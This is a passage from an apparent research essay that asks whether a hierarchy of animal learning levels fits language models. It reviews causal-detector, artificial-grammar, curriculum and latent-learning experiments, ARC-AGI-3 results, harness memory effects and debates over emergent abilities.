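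The "and" rule takes more evidence to find. Four objects can form 16 possible sets of active objects, which makes 32 hypotheses with two rules. Suppose A and B are active and the learner tests each object alone. Under the "or" rule, A and B each switch the machine on, and only one hypothesis remains. Under the "and" rule, the machine stays off all four times, and any of the 11 sets of two or more objects could still be right.

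In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared 306 adults with six language models on such a machine. They called the active objects "nexioms" so that the name would not identify a well-known experiment. The table shows how often adults and models that chose their own tests identified both the objects and the rule.

| Learner | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
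| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that the models were less accurate than the "top" adults on the "and" rule, but they selected these adults for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. The models' percentages are also less precise than they look, because each model solved only six different arrangements of objects per rule, four times each, at a setting that makes repeated answers very similar.

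Adults did better when they chose the tests themselves. In a yoked condition, each passive observer watched the tests and outcomes of an adult who had chosen freely. With the "and" rule, 69% of the active adults identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers. Other participants proposed their own tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's, and only 12% of them identified the right objects. Proposing tests therefore did not help when participants didn't see the results of those tests.

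Samiei and colleagues conclude that models do not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests. But every model in the experiment chose its own tests, so there was no passive condition for comparison. Such a condition would be easy to add by putting one model's tests and outcomes into another model's prompt.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the plain "and" and "or" versions every time, which suggests that the rules themselves are not hard for a recent model. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that language models reliably inferred "or" rules but failed on "and" rules. The newer result does not show that this bias has gone, because the prompt named both rules in advance. The model had to choose between them and find the objects, but did not have to produce the "and" rule itself.

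Alderete and colleagues also changed the rule without warning after it had worked several times. When the new rule required only one object, the model found it in 79 of the 81 runs in which it kept testing after the change. When the new rule required three objects together, the model's accuracy was 80% on its own and 100% with a harness that organised the search and alerted it to contradictions. The researchers work for Amigo AI and designed the harness.

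Both experiments fall short of Thomas's standard for level 7. His rules join classes, and the learner has to apply them to new members of those classes, but a model can learn a detector with four or five objects as a list of combinations. A stricter test would use a detector that responds to any red object together with any striped one, and would score the model's first prediction for objects it had not tested. For level 8, the detector could switch on only when both kinds of object are present or both are absent. In both tests, the prompt should not name the possible rules.

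### Artificial grammars

Researchers use artificial languages to test whether a learner can extract rules from sentences. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) repeated three experiments, originally run on people, with GPT-4o and o3-mini.

In one study, the models read passages with nine invented nouns. Some took the regular plural ending "-ka", as in "mawgka", and each of the others had its own ending. The models then formed the plurals of six new nouns. When five of the nine nouns were regular, adults used "-ka" 65% of the time, o3-mini 76% and GPT-4o 42%. When only three were regular, adults used it 52% of the time, o3-mini 57% and GPT-4o 5%. o3-mini behaved much like the adults, but it may not have learned a rule about plurals. Copying the most common ending in the passages, which was also "-ka", would have had a similar effect.

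Another language had two classes of noun-like words, A and B, each with its own marker, a and b. The phrases aA and bB were correct, while aB and bA were not. This rule is a biconditional, since the marker is a if and only if the word belongs to class A. After 24 sentences, o3-mini rejected nearly every test sentence, including the correct ones. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones, but could not explain which marker went with which class. People also found these pairings difficult.

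Even a perfect score would not have demonstrated level 8. The version with two markers and 12 words has only 12 correct phrases, and its 24 training sentences contain 48 phrases. Each correct phrase therefore appeared about four times, so a learner could have remembered them without forming any classes.

The third experiment used strings of letters from two grammars. A correct string might be "X X V J" and an incorrect one "X X T J". The models judged 120 strings and were told after each one whether they were right. Both models improved over time and did better with the simpler grammar, as people did. They could have improved by picking up which letters tend to follow each other, without learning the whole grammar. The experiment had no condition with random feedback, so it does not show how much of the improvement depended on the feedback.

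### The controls in each experiment

| Experiment | New items in the test? | Invented words? | Object-match lure? | Could training supply the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minegishi and colleagues | Yes, new shapes | Yes, as labels | Yes, but it mixed shapes | The preference for patterns, but not the pattern behind a label |
| Tong and Pehlevan | Yes, new points | No words | No | Yes, by training on the task |
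| Geerts and colleagues, small transformers | New pairs; in context, also new rankings | No words | No | Only with practice on distant pairs or linear regression |
| Geerts and colleagues, language models | New pairs of familiar things | No | No, but some rankings contradicted real sizes | Yes, size is transitive |
| Qin and colleagues | Yes, new names | Yes, in one condition | No | Yes, the relations were familiar |
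| Samiei and colleagues | No | Yes, "nexiom" | No | The rules, but not which objects were active |
| Alderete and colleagues | No | No new ones; the task used the established term "blicket" | No | The prompt named both rules |
| Ma and Xu | New nouns; new sentences in the other two experiments | Yes, but from published studies | No | Possibly, from those studies |

No experiment on language models combined new items, newly invented words and a good lure. A relational matching task in text could combine them. For example, a prompt could label "dax dax" and "fep fep" as "plim", then ask which of "wug wug" and "dax fep" is also a "plim". "Wug wug" matches the relation but uses a new word, while the lure, "dax fep", repeats words from the examples, so a model that matches words would choose the lure. Other prompts would label pairs of different words, so that a model could not succeed by always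 choosing the pair that repeats a word.

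## Do the levels form an ordered ladder in transformers?

Thomas scores an animal by the highest level it reaches, which makes sense only if an animal that passes one level could also pass every level below it. The same assumption can be tested in language models. Eight tests, one per level, can produce 2⁸ = 256 patterns of passes and failures, but only nine fit the hierarchy: no passes, level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and so on up to all eight. Thomas suspected that levels 2 and 3 may be parallel, and that levels 4 and 5 may be too. This would allow only two more patterns, one with a pass at level 3 but not level 2 and one with a pass at level 5 but not level 4.

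### What would confirm or refute the order

The table shows how results at three of the levels would bear on the prediction.

| Model | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Bearing on the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fits |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fits |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fits, but would fit any other order too |
| D | Fail | Fail | Pass | Contradicts it, if the tests at levels 3 and 5 were fair |

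Only models that pass some levels and fail others are informative, so the strongest models may be the least useful here.

Even if every model fitted the ladder, the lower levels might not be prerequisites for the higher ones, because tests that differ only in difficulty give the same pattern. Most children who can spell "rhythm" can also spell "cat", but they don't need one word to spell the other. A stricter test would disable the lower ability and check whether the higher one also disappears. Researchers can attempt this in a transformer by removing attention heads.

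The nearest evidence concerns copying, which is not one of Thomas's levels. Yin and Steinhardt linked certain attention heads to learning from worked examples. Many of these heads started out as induction heads, but removing the remaining induction heads from larger trained models did little harm to that learning. Copying may therefore help a model develop a later ability during training without remaining necessary for it. Geerts and colleagues found transitive inference in a small transformer that had no induction heads.

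### Failures that come from the test

GPT-5 did much worse on the "classical conditioning" items in ImplicitMemBench than on the causal detector task, which comes close to level 7. This may not mean that GPT-5 resembles model D, because the detector prompt states the problem openly, while the conditioning items test whether a model avoids a past failure without being told to.

Thomas proposed testing animals with the same kinds of stimuli, responses and rewards at every level. If an animal then succeeds at one level and fails at another, poor eyesight or lack of appetite cannot be the reason. To check for fatigue, he suggested going back to an easier task. For example, the rats that failed at oddity on first trials succeeded on second trials, which showed that they could smell and reach the balls and that they wanted the food. Their failures on first trials therefore needed another explanation.

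An experimenter could do the same with a language model by using one set of invented words and one answer format in every test. "Dax" and "wug" could be buttons at level 3, members of several pairs at level 5, and items to judge as same or different at level 6. Repeating an easy test at the end of a long prompt would replace the check for fatigue. But matching the materials would not make the tests equally familiar, because training text may contain many same-different puzzles and few records of button presses.

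Researchers have mostly tested different models at different levels. For example, the habituation experiment used open models of up to 14 billion weights, while the detector experiment used mostly commercial ones. No model yet appears to have a full set of results to compare with the nine patterns.

### The dispute over ranking animals

Psychologists have long argued over whether animals can be ranked on a single scale. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, recounts that Bitterman classed performance on reversal and probability tasks as "ratlike" or "fishlike" and wrote of ascending a "phyletic scale". In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that evolution is a branching tree. All living species are at the tips of its branches, so a rat is not a higher animal than a goldfish, and a series of living species does not retrace the evolution of any of them.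 Bitterman's results also did not fit a single scale well, because turtles were ratlike in spatial tasks and fishlike in visual ones.

Macphail wrote that ranking species by intelligence would be legitimate if intelligence always evolved by adding one new device at a time, with each device depending on all the earlier ones, and in the same order in every lineage. Some species would then be more advanced than others, even if only distantly related. If lineages took different paths, an animal that solves fewer problems need not resemble an ancestor of one that solves more.

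Ordering the levels in language models requires a similar assumption, which may not hold across architectures. Qiao's DeltaNet and softmax networks each showed a conditioning effect that was weak or absent in the other, so neither was simply more advanced. But both effects are types of conditioning, so they do not contradict the order of the levels.

Macphail doubted that non-human vertebrates differ in intelligence at all, which would leave nothing to rank. *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) considers three reasons why experiments had failed to demonstrate such differences among non-human animals. Psychologists might have misread the data, for example by exaggerating the role of contextual variables such as eyesight and motivation. Learning might consist of adaptations to particular habitats, which would make comparisons between species improper. Or there might be no differences, either in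 kind or in degree. Macphail found little support for the first two explanations and adopted the third as a null hypothesis for non-human vertebrates. He attributed the difference between humans and other vertebrates to a special human capacity for acquiring language.

Macphail would not accept schemes such as Thomas's until experimenters consistently reported that certain species failed certain tasks. Thomas called this condition unfair, because journals seldom publish failures and one journal had just rejected the paper on rats and oddity, but he conceded that the data did not yet refute the null hypothesis. Unpublished failures are less of a problem in research on language models, since papers reporting failures are common and anyone can retest an open model.

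Three decades later, Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021) summed up a collection of papers on the dispute in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence: Macphail Revisited*. Nearly all the papers supported Macphail's view that species do not differ in kind, but most accepted differences in degree, such as faster or more flexible learning. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on birds, argued that intelligence does vary across species.

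The hierarchy could hold even if the null hypothesis is true, because the null hypothesis is about whether species differ and the hierarchy is about which abilities depend on which. If every vertebrate reached level 6, the lower levels could still be prerequisites for the higher ones, but we couldn't learn this by comparing species, just as we can't learn the order of the levels from model C.

Macphail also proposed that forming associations may play a central role in animal intelligence, because it lets an animal detect what causes what, which matters in every habitat. Levels 2 to 5 might then be different tests of one mechanism, which would undermine the hierarchy more directly than Macphail's first claim. Macphail cites a way to check such claims from Stuart Sutherland and Nicholas Mackintosh. If one mechanism explains several abilities, a species that has one of them should have them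 all. Thomas's rats formed learning sets but did not learn oddity, which suggests that association is not enough for level 6. The requirement of a correct first response is also meant to rule out association, since an animal has formed no association with an object it has never met. But an animal can transfer an old association to a similar new object, so the new objects must not resemble the old rewarded ones more than the unrewarded ones.

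### Associationism about deep learning

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, revives the case for association using modern AI. The argument has three premises:

- Supervised learning, in which a system corrects its outputs against known targets, is at the core of most successful AI.
- This kind of learning has the features that associationists expected, because one gradual, error-driven rule works in every domain.
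- Its success defeats the old objection that association is too weak to explain human abilities.

Rothschild concludes that if AI systems are good models of human learning, they support a modest associationism about how people learn.

**Supervised learning at the core.** Rothschild uses "supervised" broadly. A language model's target is the missing word, and an image generator's is the random noise that engineers added to a picture. A game-playing system predicts how promising a position is and corrects this prediction using its own later estimates. One could object that a term this broad makes any learning supervised. Rothschild answers that the discovery was finding targets precise enough for networks to learn from in practice. That is a fair reply, but supervised learning is only one part of the game-playing system, which must also choose its moves.

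Training uses the same rule for text, images and games, reducing error in small steps. But behaviour can still change abruptly. Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning improve suddenly early in training, when induction heads formed. Rothschild acknowledges that the rule also works inside architectures that associationists never imagined, such as attention heads.

In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that, for principled reasons, such networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Language models now do both, so this premise is the strongest of the three. But when a model uses a new word correctly after one definition, it has learned the word from the prompt, with its weights fixed. The model gained this ability to learn quickly through gradual training, and Rothschild argues that the product of such training is not itself associationist.

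This last claim is too general, because a DeltaNet layer applies the Rescorla–Wagner rule as it processes the prompt. A system produced by associative learning can therefore also learn associatively.

Neither possibility shows that the levels are ordered. Rothschild's argument is about in-weights learning, whereas the hierarchy, when applied to prompts, is about in-context learning. If one training rule can produce abilities at every level, each level doesn't have to be built from the one below. The simpler abilities might still appear first, but the data or the architecture would have to cause that order.

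### A spectrum in place of levels

Lampinen and colleagues count any useful dependence on context as in-context learning, without dividing it into levels, and trace its more complex forms to ordinary language processing. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", a model must use "boys" to predict the plural "feed", which simple networks could do by 1991. A model must use more of the context to work out whether "it" refers to a trophy or a suitcase mentioned earlier, and still more to learn a task from worked examples.

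These abilities can fit such a broad, continuous definition without developing from one another or sharing a mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to copy patterns partly from simple repetition and then use the same circuits for harder tasks. But they also cite evidence that the attention heads that represent a task from instructions are mostly different from those that represent it from examples.

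"Spectrum" also suggests a single line, but the paper describes three dimensions of generalisation: how new the learned material is, how many forms of presentation a model can learn from, and how flexibly it can apply what it learns. One model might learn newer tasks while another applies familiar ones more flexibly, and neither would be further along a single line. The three dimensions fit the evidence better than a line or a ladder, but they make fewer predictions. Thomas's hierarchy, for example, rules out some combinations of success and failure.

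Lampinen and colleagues defend their definition against the objection that it is too broad to be meaningful. They point out that a model clearly learns when it reads a truly new definition and then uses it correctly. They also call the boundaries between timescales of learning somewhat arbitrary in the abstract. In current models, though, in-context and in-weights learning use different mechanisms and generalise differently, so the boundary between them is easier to test than the boundaries between levels.

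### Blocked and interleaved ordering

People sometimes learn better when related examples come together (blocked ordering) and sometimes when they are mixed (interleaved ordering). *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) starts from an experiment in which people sorted items into two categories. Blocked ordering helped by 0.47 standard deviations when a simple rule separated the categories, such as short lines versus long ones, and interleaving helped by 0.33 standard deviations when the category depended on two features together.

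A second experiment used a grid on which an animal's colour set its horizontal position and its species set its vertical position, or the reverse. People saw nine of the 25 combinations and had to place the rest. After blocked ordering, 47 of 58 people succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaving.

Russin and colleagues gave versions of both tasks to small transformers. Networks that could learn only by changing their weights did better with interleaving, because under blocked ordering the second group of examples overwrote what they had learned from the first. In the grid task, they memorised the nine examples but could not place new combinations. Other networks, which had first practised on many similar tasks, could learn a new one from the prompt. They did better with blocked ordering and placed new combinations almost perfectly. When the researchers rotated the grid so that no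 simple rule applied, learning from the prompt failed. The errors then caused larger changes to the weights, and the advantage of interleaving returned.

The networks also retained less of what they learned in context. When the researchers suppressed attention to some of the examples, the networks learned more slowly and made more errors, but later remembered more without the prompt. People show a similar trade-off, retaining more of what they learn when their working memory is under heavier load.

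The category tasks belong at about level 6, since the test used new items. But which order worked better depended on whether a network learned from its prompt or by changing its weights, and the level alone would not predict this. The kind of task still mattered because it determined whether learning from the prompt could succeed. The timescale of learning therefore adds to the levels but does not replace them.

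GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also solved the grid task from nine examples. They did better with blocked ordering and poorly on the rotated grid. Both models are now old, and Russin and colleagues did not test what they would have learned from further training.

### Which kind of learning comes first

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, ask when training favours each timescale. They compare in-context learning to a water flea growing a protective helmet when it detects a predator's chemicals, and in-weights learning to the slow genetic change of a species. Flexibility helps when the environment keeps changing and gives reliable cues, while a fixed trait is enough when the environment is stable.

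In one task, a four-layer transformer labelled handwritten characters from 1,623 classes as 0 or 1. Each prompt included a labelled example of the class in question, so the model could either copy that label or rely on its weights. Ku and colleagues varied how often the true labels changed during training and how often the labels in the prompt were right. They then tested the model on prompts that conflicted with its training, using this score:

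> preference for context = error against the trained answer / (error against the prompt's answer + error against the trained answer)

If the error is 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the trained answer, the score is 0.9, so the model mostly follows the prompt.

Stable labels favoured in-weights learning, while in-context learning did better when labels changed and the prompt was reliable. The one exception to the biological pattern was that when the labels in the prompt were always right, the model kept using them even if the true labels never changed, perhaps because memorising 1,623 classes was harder than copying a label from the prompt.

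The two kinds of learning appeared in different orders in different tasks. With stable character labels, the model relied first on the prompt and later on its weights, but the order reversed when the task was to predict points on a wave. Ku and colleagues explain this by how hard each method is to learn. They tested the explanation by cutting the number of character classes to 100, which made memorising easier, and the model then relied on its weights before switching to the prompt.

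These experiments compare two timescales, not eight levels, so they do not rule out a fixed order among the levels within a prompt. They do show that an order seen in one training run may come from the data.

### Latent learning

Thomas's list has no entry for latent learning. In the maze experiments that Tolman discussed, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but ran to the right places when they were later hungry or thirsty.

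*Latent learning* tested whether transformers do the same. In one experiment, networks learned thousands of facts like "Plato taught Aristotle" in one direction. They could answer "Who did Plato teach?" from their weights. They could answer the reverse question, "Who taught Aristotle?", when the original fact was in the prompt, but almost always failed without it, even though they had practised reversing many other facts.

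A second experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. The networks could recite a codebook's full definition but could not encode a message with symbols they had seen only in the definition. Both problems largely disappeared when the researchers put the relevant training document back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. Irrelevant documents alone did not help much.

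The experiment closest to Tolman's design used a simulated maze with 20 objects. Agents trained to reach 15 of them and often went past the other five. Putting records of earlier runs back into their context helped them reach those five, but they still reached the trained objects much more often.

Retrieval is only a partial remedy. The researchers chose the right documents for the model, which avoids the hard problem of finding them. To learn to use context, the networks also needed training examples that paired a fact with its reversal in one document. Without these, accuracy on held-out reversals was only about 12%, even with retrieval. Networks also generalised fairly well from their weights alone when similar items shared many features.

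In these experiments, the same network could answer the same question correctly or incorrectly depending on whether the information was in its weights or in the prompt, so a single score for the network would hide the difference. In-context learning is also not always the higher form, since the small transformers that Geerts and colleagues trained only on neighbouring pairs made transitive inferences from their weights but not from the prompt.

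### What human text does to the order

Unlike an animal, a language model learns from the start from text by people who already have concepts and logic. Repetition, rewards, comparisons and "if and only if" all appear in the same data, so nothing in this training requires a model to learn conditioning before it is exposed to logical rules.

The way people write and teach could also create an order that looks like a hierarchy. Simple repetition is more common in text than biconditionals, so a model trains on more examples of it and may learn it earlier. Textbooks often introduce easy cases before hard ones, and a model may reproduce that sequence when a prompt resembles a lesson.

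Blocked ordering illustrates the problem. In an earlier version of their work, *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) confirmed that the practice data determined whether their small transformers showed an advantage for blocked ordering. For large language models, they could only speculate that the advantage comes from the way people write, with connected points following one another. They add that limits of the human brain may shape how people write. If so, a model could acquire a human-like pattern from text without having the limits that produced it in people.

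An experimenter could separate these causes by training small transformers on artificial sequences instead of human text. The sequences would contain repeated items, cues followed by outcomes, choices followed by rewards, and same-different problems. The experimenter would vary how common each kind was. If the models always learned the most common kind first, the order would come from the data. If they never made same-different judgements before they could learn from cues, even when same-different problems were far more common, that would be evidence for the hierarchy that human text could not explain. Removing the attention heads that handle cues would then show whether same-different judgements still depend on the ability to learn from cues.

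## Did the levels predict recent jumps in what models can do?

If the lower levels are prerequisites for the higher ones, a model's results today should limit what its successors can do next. For example, models that still fail at level 5 should not suddenly become good at tasks that need level 7. To test such a forecast, researchers would have to:

- give the level tests before the jump in ability
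- state in advance what score counts as a pass
- measure the later ability with different tasks
- show that the levels forecast it better than general benchmark scores or training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training

No study appears to meet all four conditions. The experiments described so far each cover a few levels at most, and none used its results to forecast a later ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys ways to forecast new abilities, such as extrapolating from a model's training error or from its results on proxy tasks. A level test would be another proxy task. For now, researchers can only look back at a recent jump and check whether results at the levels gave any sign of it.

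### Games without instructions

The clearest recent jump is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game has at least six puzzles, which the foundation calls levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules from earlier ones. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

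The score depends on the number of actions:

> score for a puzzle = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished that puzzle the first time they played the game. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%. Reasoning does not count as an action, unfinished puzzles score zero, and later puzzles carry more weight.

ARC Prize tests models on 55 unpublished games, and since September it has reported results from two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps a record of the game and the model's replies, and the model can leave notes for itself in those replies. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after each action and drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and replaces old turns with a summary.

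| Release in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| By May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

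The March figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the GPT-5.5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both of Astra's scores and reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of puzzles. The three latest Standard scores, which accompanied the results ARC Prize released on 4 December, come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

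Most of the other figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that does not label the harness. Opus 5's score is presumably from the Standard harness, because ARC Prize was not yet reporting Provider Adapter scores. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is presumably from the Provider Adapter, since it is far above that model's Standard score.

### What other scores would have predicted

To be useful, a level test would have to beat the benchmarks that already exist. An obvious rival is ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid, without any interaction. ARC Prize's table contains eight models that scored below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 and also have a score on ARC-AGI-3. None of them scored much above 10% on ARC-AGI-3. Above 80%, however, ARC-AGI-2 was a poor guide:

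| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Differences between harnesses may explain part of this spread. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 came out in the same month, and the one with the lower ARC-AGI-2 score did almost four times as well on the games, so a better forecast was possible in principle.

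The available results at the levels would not have predicted the recent jumps. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores on Minegishi's relational matching task, which is at level 6, but scored 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.4% respectively on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. GPT-5 did well on the causal detector task, which is close to level 7, yet GPT-5.5 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games.

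This is consistent with the hierarchy, since a model can have one prerequisite for a task long before it has the others. But a test that the best models already pass cannot help predict when they will master the games. The detector tasks gave the model an explicit problem with only a few objects. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to find out what its actions do, guess the goal, and then carry out a long series of actions.

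Harder tests of levels 3 and 4 might have been more informative than another test of concepts. For example, the chaining test with invented buttons could use longer and longer sequences that the model has to discover for itself. A series of these problems would also measure learning sets, because a model that learns how to investigate one problem should need fewer actions on the next. No one appears to have given these tests to the models in the table.

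### Learning or memory?

In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness forced the model to work out the game again before every action. Keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old turns raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model improved because it had more of its earlier experience in the prompt to learn from, not because it had become better at learning.

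ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both sides have a point, because a fixed harness is better for comparing models, while a company's own harness is closer to what its customers use. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports did this when they set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

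Memory settings do not explain all of the improvement between July and September. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the unpublished ones. Astra scored 62.7% on the unpublished games without either setting. Astra may have been better at learning, planning or reading the grid, but it may also have written better notes, a memory skill that a fixed harness does not control for.

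Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, isolated the effect of memory with 200 short artificial tasks. In each task, the model saw a fact early on and later needed it to choose among ten options. GPT-6 Luna was always right when its prompt contained the full history. When the harness had dropped the turn containing the fact, the model was right 7.5% of the time, about chance. When it could look the fact up again, it did, and its accuracy returned to 100%. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast, except that it declined to choose when the fact was gone. A capable model can therefore appear to have learned nothing just because the harness dropped earlier turns from its prompt.

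Inviting GPT-6 Luna to take notes raised its success rate from 7.5% to only 28.5%. The model always used the fact correctly when its notes contained it, but they still did so in only 21.5% of the tasks, so the difficulty was in knowing what to write down.

Lencevicius also changed the ARC-AGI-3 harness one part at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games:

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning kept | Average score |
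|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard harness) | Yes | No | 9% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63% |
| Summarised | No | No | 36% |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 72% |

Most of the difference between the two harnesses disappeared once old turns were summarised, even though the model's private reasoning was still discarded. A result for Astra also suggests that keeping private reasoning was not the main cause of the difference. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, when there should have been little private reasoning to keep.

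However, the four-game experiment is small. Each average comes from one counted run per game, and two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58% and 18%. Lencevicius also chose games where the Provider Adapter was already known to help.

Some harnesses give the model a method as well as a memory. Schema, built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4%. A high score on public games is weaker evidence of learning than a high score on hidden ones, because harness designers can study the public games first. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

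Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that reached 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Its weights did not change in response to the test games, so it learned each game's rules only through its context and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses. But *Continual-ARC* (2026) repeated some tasks to see whether harnesses would remember the answers, and no harness stored what it needed when the choice was left to it.

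Existing level tests would not have revealed the memory problem, because their prompts are short enough that the harness drops nothing. An experimenter could reveal it with a delay, by teaching a model a pairing, adding more text than the harness can hold, and then testing the pairing. A model may score below its true level if the harness deletes the history, just as an animal may if it has poor eyesight.

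To measure learning without differences in memory or exploration, an experimenter could give every model the same complete record of someone else's first 50 actions in a game and ask it to predict what the next action does. A newer model that predicted better would have learned more from the same evidence, but perhaps because it read the grid more accurately. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on ARC-AGI-3. To check whether perception explains the better predictions, the experimenter could add a description of the grid in words.

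### Real jumps and jumps produced by the score

In research on language models, an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti and colleagues take this definition from Jason Wei and colleagues, who listed 137 such abilities in 2022. Performance on tasks that test these abilities stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises sharply.

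Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a sum right rises steadily with size. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is correct, a model that gets 50% of digits right will score about 3%, one that gets 80% right will score about 33%, and one that gets 95% right will score about 77%. The steady improvement in accuracy on each digit then looks like a sudden ability to add.

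ARC-AGI-3's scoring can have a similar effect. A model must finish one puzzle to reach the next, later puzzles count for more, and the formula squares the ratio of actions. The table shows the expected score in a game with five puzzles, weighted from 1 to 5, for a model with the same chance of finishing each puzzle it reaches.

| Chance of finishing each puzzle | Score with as many actions as people | Score with twice as many |
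|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 12% | 3% |
| 90% | 69% | 17% |

A model that improved from 25% at twice the human number of actions to 50% and then 90%, both at the human number, would score 0.7%, 12% and 69%. These hypothetical scores are similar to the real ones, which were 0.5%, 7.8% and 62.7%. The scoring may therefore have made steady progress look abrupt. The progress itself was real, because the best models went from finishing very little to finishing nearly everything. Plotting the share of puzzles finished and the number of actions separately would show how sudden the change was.

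In reply to the general objection, Berti and colleagues say that smoother metrics remove some jumps but not all. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without, so the average over many runs rises gradually even though individual runs jump. They also argue against using benchmark curves to look for emergence. Better evidence would be a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the ability, along with a change in behaviour when researchers interfere with that mechanism. Researchers have not tested most of the 137 abilities this way.

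A jump in the number of fully correct answers can still matter in practice, even if the underlying progress was smooth, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with only four of its five digits right.

### A jump with a known mechanism

Induction heads come closest to meeting the survey's standard. Olsson and colleagues saw a sudden improvement as these heads formed. The metric cannot easily explain it, because they measured prediction error, which changes continuously and so reflects partial improvement.

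The change may be abrupt because an induction head depends on information from an earlier head, and that information is of little use for copying until the induction head can read it. As a rough illustration, suppose that copying works only when both heads succeed, and that they succeed independently. Raising each head's success rate from 10% to 90% would then raise the success rate of copying from 1% to 81%.

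Olsson and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the architecture so that a single layer could match a token with its predecessor. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump, which they normally don't, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a coincidence in timing.

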